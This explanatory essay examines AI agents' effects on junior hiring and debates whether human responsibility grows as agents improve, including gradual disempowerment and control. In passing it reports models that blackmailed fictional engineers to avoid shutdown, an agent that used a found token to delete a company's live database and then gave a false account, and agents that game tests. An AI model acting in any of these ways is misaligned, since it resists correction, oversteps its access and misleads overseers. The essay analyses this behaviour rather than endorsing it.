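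Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Beginners are harder to train from a distance, and the jobs people can do at home are often the ones a language model can help with. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking countries. Once they accounted for remote work, the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP records and still found an effect of AI exposure. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and adverts. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role.

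Adjusting for education shrinks the gap more than any other adjustment. It halves the gap for the youngest workers, and in a sample of firms followed only since 2021 it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, a remainder that could be due to chance. Whether the adjusted figure is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, falling demand for graduates is part of AI's effect, and the adjustment wrongly removes it. The adjustment is right if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education.

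The gap may also be much smaller outside ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the youngest workers in the ADP sample grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. In the government's large American Community Survey, the difference was about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for young Americans in general, though it is better evidence of a change at large employers, plausibly caused in part by AI.

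### Do experienced workers gain?

Experienced workers have so far avoided the decline. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. That is within the range for the other occupations, where employment grew by 5% to 16% depending on the age group. Demand for experience has held steady, as the claim about human direction predicts, but it has not clearly risen because of AI.

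Anthropic classifies each request as automation, in which Claude does the task, or augmentation, in which Claude helps a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that differ by one standard deviation (a typical amount) on each measure. More automation was associated with about 10% less employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds and had little connection with the employment of people over 40. More augmentation was associated with about 2.4% more growth for 41- to 49-year-olds. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners and complementing experienced people, though the gain for experienced people is small. The classification doesn't isolate oversight, because somebody who gives an agent a whole task and then carefully checks the result would probably count under automation.

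Pay should be a more sensitive sign, because employers who compete for scarce judgement have to offer more for it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reports figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code, a non-profit that teaches programming. Job adverts for beginners in software development fell by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers rose sharply. That period began when technology firms had barely begun to recover from their pandemic hiring, so AI can't explain the whole fall in adverts.

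In the ADP payroll data, by contrast, the pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT appeared, although the difference has since shrunk. This doesn't necessarily mean that beginners became more valuable. If a firm has three beginners on $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 and stops filling the lowest-paid post, their average pay rises from $80,000 to $90,000 without anyone getting a raise.

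To get round this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated people who stayed with one employer from new recruits. Among those who stayed, real pay grew more slowly in more exposed occupations, whatever the worker's age. Among new recruits, starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed occupations, but only for older people. Employers may therefore be paying slightly more to attract experienced workers, but not to keep them. These differences are small compared with the gap in employment, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in the most exposed jobs.

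Edlich and Slok (2026) reach nearly the opposite result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo. Across 321 occupations, they found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 where people used Claude most. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant effect. An average across all ages can miss a fall in employment confined to the young, which may explain why the two studies disagree about employment. It doesn't explain why one found an effect on pay and the other found hardly any. Neither study found a general rise in pay in exposed occupations, which would have been the clearest sign that AI was making people's judgement scarcer.

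### Customer service

Customer service is a useful case because companies gave it to chatbots early. A chart from the ADP data, reproduced by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, shows that employment of older American customer service workers stayed fairly stable or grew while employment of the youngest fell. The clothes shop might similarly keep the clerk who can calm a furious customer and stop recruiting people to answer questions about delivery times. These figures are consistent with steady demand for experience, but they don't show whether experienced staff now supervise chatbots, because their job title would be the same if they still answered every customer themselves.

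### Posts for supervising agents

The prediction that employers will create new posts is the hardest to check. The ADP study sorts jobs by an official American classification from 2010, which has no category for supervising AI agents. If the shop hired an "agent operations lead", that person would appear under an older heading, such as customer service supervisor. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out more generally that standard statistics can be poor at capturing jobs that emerge from new technology.

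Job adverts reflect changes in work sooner than official occupational categories do. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that demand for "AI fluency" has grown by a factor of 11 since 2022, though from almost nothing. This is not the same as demand for people to supervise AI agents, because it also includes offices that want staff to draft emails with a chatbot.

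New posts may be the wrong thing to count, because most of the supervisory work in the earlier examples went to people who kept their job titles. Programmers still call themselves programmers when an agent writes the code, and the shop's buyer is still a buyer. Entry-level titles can hide changes too. Dan Priest, US chief AI officer at the consultancy PwC, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*, that employers are changing what they ask for in entry-level roles. If employers now advertise for junior buyers who can spot an agent's mistakes, a count of junior adverts would not show that change.

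A better measure would be based on the duties listed in each advert. Economists could count the adverts that mention reviewing an agent's work or setting its limits, and compare the pay with that of otherwise similar jobs. These counts still wouldn't show how many people were hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

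### Agents or AI in general

Almost none of these statistics separate agents from chatbots and other AI, and adoption surveys have the same limitation. Genre and Parpais report that in the Banque de France survey, two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees said they were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. A firm counts as a user whether an agent runs its accounts or an employee translates letters with a chatbot. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, still describes adoption by firms as modest and says that studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment.

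Timing gives a rough indication of how much agents have contributed to the employment gap for young workers in the ADP records. The large firms that Armstrong and Shah interviewed only began to discuss agents towards the end of a study that ran from 2023 to 2025. The gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, so agents can hardly have caused most of it. It grew by another four points in the following year, as agents spread, but it had been widening at a similar pace before they arrived.

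## Does human responsibility grow as agents become more capable?

Labour statistics can't show whether people will go on directing agents, because most of them describe a time before agents were common. The claim that human responsibility grows with agents' capability depends instead on an argument with four premises:

1. More capable agents do more for each instruction.
2. The purposes and values they follow must come from people.
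3. Somebody who can face sanctions, such as losing money or a job, must verify the results and answer for them.
4. Agents can't fill that position.

Therefore, human responsibility grows.

"Must" here could mean either that somebody at the clothes shop *ought* to decide how generous refunds should be and answer for lost customers, or that somebody *will*. A forecast that responsibility will grow depends on the second meaning, because people often neglect what they ought to do. At the software company that told its developers to double their output, the number of code changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, whether or not somebody ought to have reviewed them.

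### Premise 1: more capable agents do more for each instruction

Agents can do more for each instruction than they used to. OpenAI's model settled open problems in mathematics mostly from single prompts. But the principal decides how much to delegate. A shop could have a refund agent capable of completing a 27-hour task and still give it only the same ten-minute refunds, using the better agent just to handle them more accurately.

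People tend to delegate more to agents as the agents become more capable, though an organization doesn't have to. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically, and the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work have grown.

Mistakes that come from one instruction tend to occur together, and this is a better reason to expect higher stakes from more capable agents than the amount of work they do. If an agent does ten times as many tasks per instruction but makes a tenth as many mistakes per task, the expected number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and each wrong order costs £1,000. If the errors are independent, about ten orders will be wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 20. If the only possible error is misreading the manager's instruction, there is a 99% chance that every order is right and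 a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The average loss is £10,000 in both cases, but in the second a single misreading could lose £1 million.

### Premise 2: purposes and values must come from people

Agents can learn much of what people want by watching their decisions, but this doesn't give agents the right to decide. It would be more troubling if people kept the right to set purposes but lost the power to make institutions act on them.

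In 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described how this could happen without any AI system suddenly seizing power, a process they called "gradual disempowerment". They describe a possible path but offer no evidence that society is on it, and no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out.

The path begins with competition, which rewards delegation. Suppose the shop's agent gets 2% of orders wrong, so that each £30 check saves £16 on average. A shop that keeps checking on principle loses £14 an order, or £8,400 a month on 600 orders, and a rival that doesn't check can charge less. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects moral pressure to delegate too. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast about global problems, that once machines are better at surgery,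 putting a human surgeon in charge will look irresponsible.

Institutions then come to depend less on people. The shop no longer needs what its buyer knows, and the government can tax the shop's profits instead of the buyer's income. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because free, educated people made countries richer and stronger.

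Finally, people lose the influence that this dependence gave them. Buyers can threaten to strike only if the shop can't order coats without them. In Duvenaud's words, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in another, because companies that grow rich by using AI can spend the money on politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the influence the tobacco industry once had.

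Economists would object that people can always find work they are relatively good at, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks hiring people may be more trouble than it is worth, just as companies wouldn't want to employ 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

None of this requires an AI system to disobey its owner. People would still formally set purposes, much as Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name although he has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise voters a human in the loop and then fail to keep the promise, because a country that kept it would fall behind its rivals.

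The process could start before agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, more of the economy's important work will drift away from those values, even though people take part in all of it.

### What critics say about gradual disempowerment

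*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong criticizing the 2025 paper, argues that people don't need wages to have economic power because they will own the companies and machines and receive the income. It adds that governments could tax whatever AI systems earn for themselves. Some of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments that owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights, and that people who lose their savings have nothing to fall back on if they can't earn wages. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud adds that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

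The critic also expects powerful people to have truthful AI advisers who would warn them in time. Duvenaud considers good advice the best reason for hope but doubts it will be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Makers of clickbait may know it wastes people's time but still make it because more useful videos get fewer views. Governments might also keep the most helpful systems for themselves, since few would want citizens to have AI that could organise effective protests against them.

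The critic thinks that if AI systems do what their owners want, a few people will end up with most of the power, and finds it hard to see how even those few would lose it. The critic guesses that everybody losing power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The co-authors reply that presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they control them.

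The critic's own forecast weakens the claim about human responsibility nearly as much. People would still set the purposes, but perhaps only a few dozen of them would do so. Their responsibility would grow enormously, while almost everyone else's would shrink.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the conflict and collective resistance that new technologies tend to provoke. The lawsuits against OpenAI and the EU's oversight rules are small examples. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a similar point about the comparison with monarchs, arguing that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed, since Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed.

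Duvenaud expects resistance but thinks it could backfire. Unemployed people who depend on government payments would have the time and a strong motive to campaign for more, and governments might respond by restricting protest. Both outcomes have historical precedents, and we can't tell which to expect by measuring what agents can do.

Wiblin's summary of the interview gives Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100 as 70–80%. The figure covers any route to losing much of what people value, including a sudden takeover, so it isn't an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone.

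Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major company decisions, the cultural content it produces and its use in making policy and law. They also discuss requiring human oversight, limiting agents' autonomy in some areas and taxing revenue from AI. According to EconoTimes, they acknowledge that such measures could mean losing some of AI's benefits, that companies might evade them, and that they may work poorly unless many countries adopt them. Nobody has yet worked out how much influence people would have to lose before governments should act.

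A tax would not remove the shop's incentive to delegate unless it exceeded the £14 the shop saves on each order by not checking. The tax could still give people an income that doesn't depend on wages. But the government would have to keep paying that income after it no longer needed those people, which is the situation Duvenaud fears.

### Premise 3: somebody who can face sanctions must verify and answer for the results

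Verifying a result is a separate job from being accountable for it. A shop owner can be accountable for thousands of refunds they have never seen. If machines could verify results, people might only have to be accountable for them.

Hill examines what would happen if machine evaluation became very cheap, starting with Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev gives other software a decision, such as "valid claim", and a probability, rather than writing text. TypeSafe named it after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people found more uses for the engines.

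Hill proposes that evaluation might follow the same pattern. If it becomes cheap enough, organisations will do much more of it instead of just spending less on their current evaluations. This should happen only where they want to check many things and where other costs, such as collecting evidence and handling exceptions, don't cancel the saving. Hill presents this as a hypothesis for others to test and relies on no independent evidence that Jev is as cheap as TypeSafe reports.

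Automated evaluation could therefore reduce people's work or increase it. Suppose the shop's staff now check 1,000 of the 10,000 refunds each month. If a machine checks all 10,000 and passes 3% to staff, they have only 300 to check. But if the machine checks five separate steps in every refund, and 3% of those checks raise a question, staff have 1,500 questions to settle. The extra checks would also reveal more problems.

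Machine judges tend to make the same mistakes, so using several of them doesn't solve the problem. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, their judgments provided about as much information as two independent votes.

A standard formula for correlated measurements shows why adding judges may not help much. If *n* judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, they are worth

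*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. For nine judges to be worth two, *r* has to be about 0.44. At that correlation, 100 judges are worth less than 2.3 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more. Kohli's result applies only to the models and tasks in that study, and real judges won't fit the formula exactly. But it does suggest that the shop would gain more from one person who opens the sales table than from another ten models reading the same order.

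Independent judges would still make the same mistake if they all received the same faulty evidence. If the ordering agent's summary omits that the sales figures include returned coats, every judge could correctly conclude that an order for 400 extra coats fits the summary. Hill adds that somebody has to choose the criteria. A machine can check a million refunds against a 30-day rule, but those checks don't show that 30 days was a sensible limit.

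Hill doesn't assume that people are better judges, however, and expects routine human checking to disappear in some places, most likely where criteria are stable, evidence is available and mistakes are easy to measure.

Mathematical proof meets all of those conditions, which makes it the hardest case for this premise. The proof checker Lean tests each step against fixed logical rules, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the language model that wrote the proof. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the formal statement is proved, and a mathematician who rereads the proof adds nothing to its certainty. Unlike Lean, the mathematician could lose their job for a mistake, but that doesn't make them a better checker.

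Lean can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, though. It accepts a correct proof of a trivial fact about one large number as readily as the solution to a problem mathematicians have worked on for a century. Another AI system could rank theorems by importance, but if importance depends on what mathematicians care about, the ranking is right only while mathematicians agree with it.

Most work is harder to verify than a proof. Software can confirm that a refund matches the price on the receipt, but not that the refund policy treats customers fairly. Automatic tests of code are also weaker than Lean, because agents sometimes pass them without doing the task. People will probably do less of the verifying where good automatic checks exist. The premise is easier to defend if it requires only that a person choose what the machines check and answer for the results.

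### Premise 4: agents can't fill that position

Holding somebody accountable can compensate the victim, give people a reason to take care and produce an explanation. An agent with no money or career can't compensate a victim, and the threat of losing money or a career can't give it a reason to take care. But other arrangements might serve some of these purposes without a person answering for each result.

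Insurance can compensate victims. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell agents' work with a guarantee attached, an arrangement they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Such a company's value would depend more on how well it could price and absorb rare, large losses than on how much work its agents could produce.

Insurers would still care about verification. Suppose the shop places 100 orders a month, its agent gets 10% of them wrong, and each mistake costs £1,000. Without checks, the expected loss is £10,000 a month. Checking every order, at £30 each, costs £3,000 and catches 80% of errors, which reduces the expected loss to £2,000. If the insurer covers everything and can't see whether the shop checks, the shop saves £3,000 by not checking, so the insurer has to charge at least £10,000. If the insurer can see the checks, it could charge around £2,000, and the shop would pay about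 £5,000 in total for checks and insurance. This gives the insurer a reason to demand checks, though they might be automatic.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A fault in a widely used model could make thousands of insured shops order too many coats in the same week. An insurer would have to hold enough money to cover all those losses at once, or it could not honor its guarantee.

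A bond is money that the owner sets aside and forfeits if the agent causes harm. To bear the full cost of the agent's mistakes on average, the owner has to forfeit more than each discovered mistake costs, because some go unnoticed. If people discover only one in four mistakes and each costs £1,000, the owner has to forfeit £4,000 per discovery. Because the owner supplies the money, a bond is a way of sanctioning the owner in advance.

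Making the agent a legal person goes further, because the agent could then own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. Its owner could give it enough money to pay for the harm it does, but a fine deters only those who want to keep their money. When a court fines a company, its shareholders lose money. If nobody owned the agent, the threat of a fine or a shutdown could influence it only if it wanted to keep its money or go on operating.

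Developers might be able to train an agent to have such wants, but doing so would be risky. In Anthropic's tests, some models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers companies made up entirely of AI systems and raises concerns about training those systems to make money. It favors having a person as the ultimate owner if there isn't strong evidence that the systems have good values. It also questions why AI systems would ever come to own much capital, but legal personhood would give them a way to do so.

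It is hard to explain an agent's actions with any of these methods. Logs can show what an agent did, but its own account of why it did it may be false, as with the "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Somebody also has to decide what to change afterwards.

This premise therefore holds for now, with a qualification. An agent can't usefully bear sanctions, but its principal needn't bear all of them. If an insurer covers losses from wrong orders above the first £5,000 a month, the shop can grow from 100 orders to 10,000 without risking more of its own money on mistakes, apart from premiums.

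### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Someone who accepts all four premises could conclude that people should not build agents whose actions no one can answer for. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by considering risk. They argue against developing fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, mainly because such agents could override human control.

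Researchers collected descriptions of agents from research, industry surveys, products and news reports, and asked how greater autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. One danger is that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without error, but only a 13% chance of completing 200. Another danger is hijacking, where an outsider tricks an agent into revealing confidential information and then uses it to do further harm.

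Mitchell and colleagues recognise that autonomy has benefits. An agent could help a blind person navigate a busy staircase, and it could treat customers consistently because it doesn't get tired or hungry. They favour semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, because these offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

Coding agents already write and run new code routinely, so the proposal depends on whether their limits hold. An agent that runs its code in a sealed test system is still within limits that people set. PocketOS's agent had written rules and a test copy to work in, but it found a token that let it delete live data. By this standard, a company can make a semi-autonomous agent almost fully autonomous by leaving a password to its live systems in a file the agent can read.

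The paper identifies kinds of harm better than it shows how often they occur. Product descriptions can't show whether, for example, the extra convenience outweighs the extra errors. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes also do better than the 200-step calculation implies.

The critic of gradual disempowerment takes nearly the opposite view, that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be a serious mistake if the AI has good values. The critic argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-behaved system might serve them better than they serve themselves. But this argument requires strong evidence that the system has good values, which agents that still cheat on tests, even rarely, don't provide.

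Semi-autonomous systems may also be less safe than they sound, because approval fatigue weakens any control that relies on constant attention. A £500 spending limit may be more reliable than asking a buyer to approve each order, because the limit still works when the buyer is tired.

Competition is the greatest practical obstacle to this proposal. A developer that stops short of full autonomy may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear losing out to its rivals. The proposal would therefore need the same kind of international agreement as Kulveit and colleagues' measures.

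### How soon full automation might come

The argument for growing responsibility depends partly on there being work that only people can do. Suppose people have to do a share *f* of each job, and agents do the rest in almost no time. Each hour of human work then supports 1/*f* hours' worth of output, which rises from ten hours' worth to 100 as *f* falls from 10% to 1%. In this simple model, the output that depends on each human hour grows fastest as *f* approaches zero, and when *f* reaches zero the job needs no human work.

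Informed people disagree about when that might happen. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

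Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), released in June, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events.

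These dates refer to different milestones, so we can't tell how much the forecasters disagree. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before the results in mathematics that changed Patel's mind, and might give earlier dates now. But outperforming people in mathematics, where Lean can check the answers, is weak evidence about work whose quality nobody can quickly judge.

The difference matters to a junior buyer who starts work in 2026 at age 22. If Patel is right, AI will match the best buyers when the junior is about 26, perhaps before the training has proved worthwhile. On Erdil's median estimate, full automation comes when the buyer is 36, and on the institute's dates, AI reaches the institute's milestone when the buyer is between 43 and 46. The EU's oversight duties for recruitment systems start in December 2027, so on Patel's timetable the people who carry them out would have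 only two or three years before AI matched the best of them.

After full automation, nobody would need people to plan, execute or verify work. People could still have the right to set purposes, and the law could still hold owners liable for harm. Neither would depend on how well people could do the work. The case for human responsibility would then depend on whether people could enforce those rights, which gradual disempowerment puts in doubt.

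### Which kind of growth each objection affects

Growing responsibility can mean that more depends on each human decision, that people spend more working time directing and checking agents, or that people have more control over what happens. The objections affect these meanings differently.

| Objection | Stakes of each human decision | Working time | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals can give a better agent the same work | Needn't rise | Little effect | People keep it |
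| Gradual disempowerment | Rise for the few who still decide | Falls as institutions stop needing people | Most people lose it |
| Cheap machine verification | Rise for whoever chooses the criteria | Falls, unless organisations check much more | Moves towards whoever decides which cases people see |
| Insurance and bonds | Insurance lowers the principal's own losses, while bonds keep them with the owner | Depends on what checks insurers demand | Insurers gain some |
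| Legal personhood for agents | Fall for owners | Little direct effect | Falls if agents own themselves |
| Not building fully autonomous agents | Stay limited | Stays higher than it otherwise would | People keep it if the limits hold |
| Early full automation | Very high for the few decisions left | Approaches zero | Depends on whether people can enforce their rights |

Control is the hardest of the three to judge, because people can lose control of an agent's individual actions and still control what they care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* bases its framework on this distinction. The shop's owner may never see a refund decision but can still control how the shop treats its customers, as long as complaints reach the owner, who can change the policy or switch the agent off.
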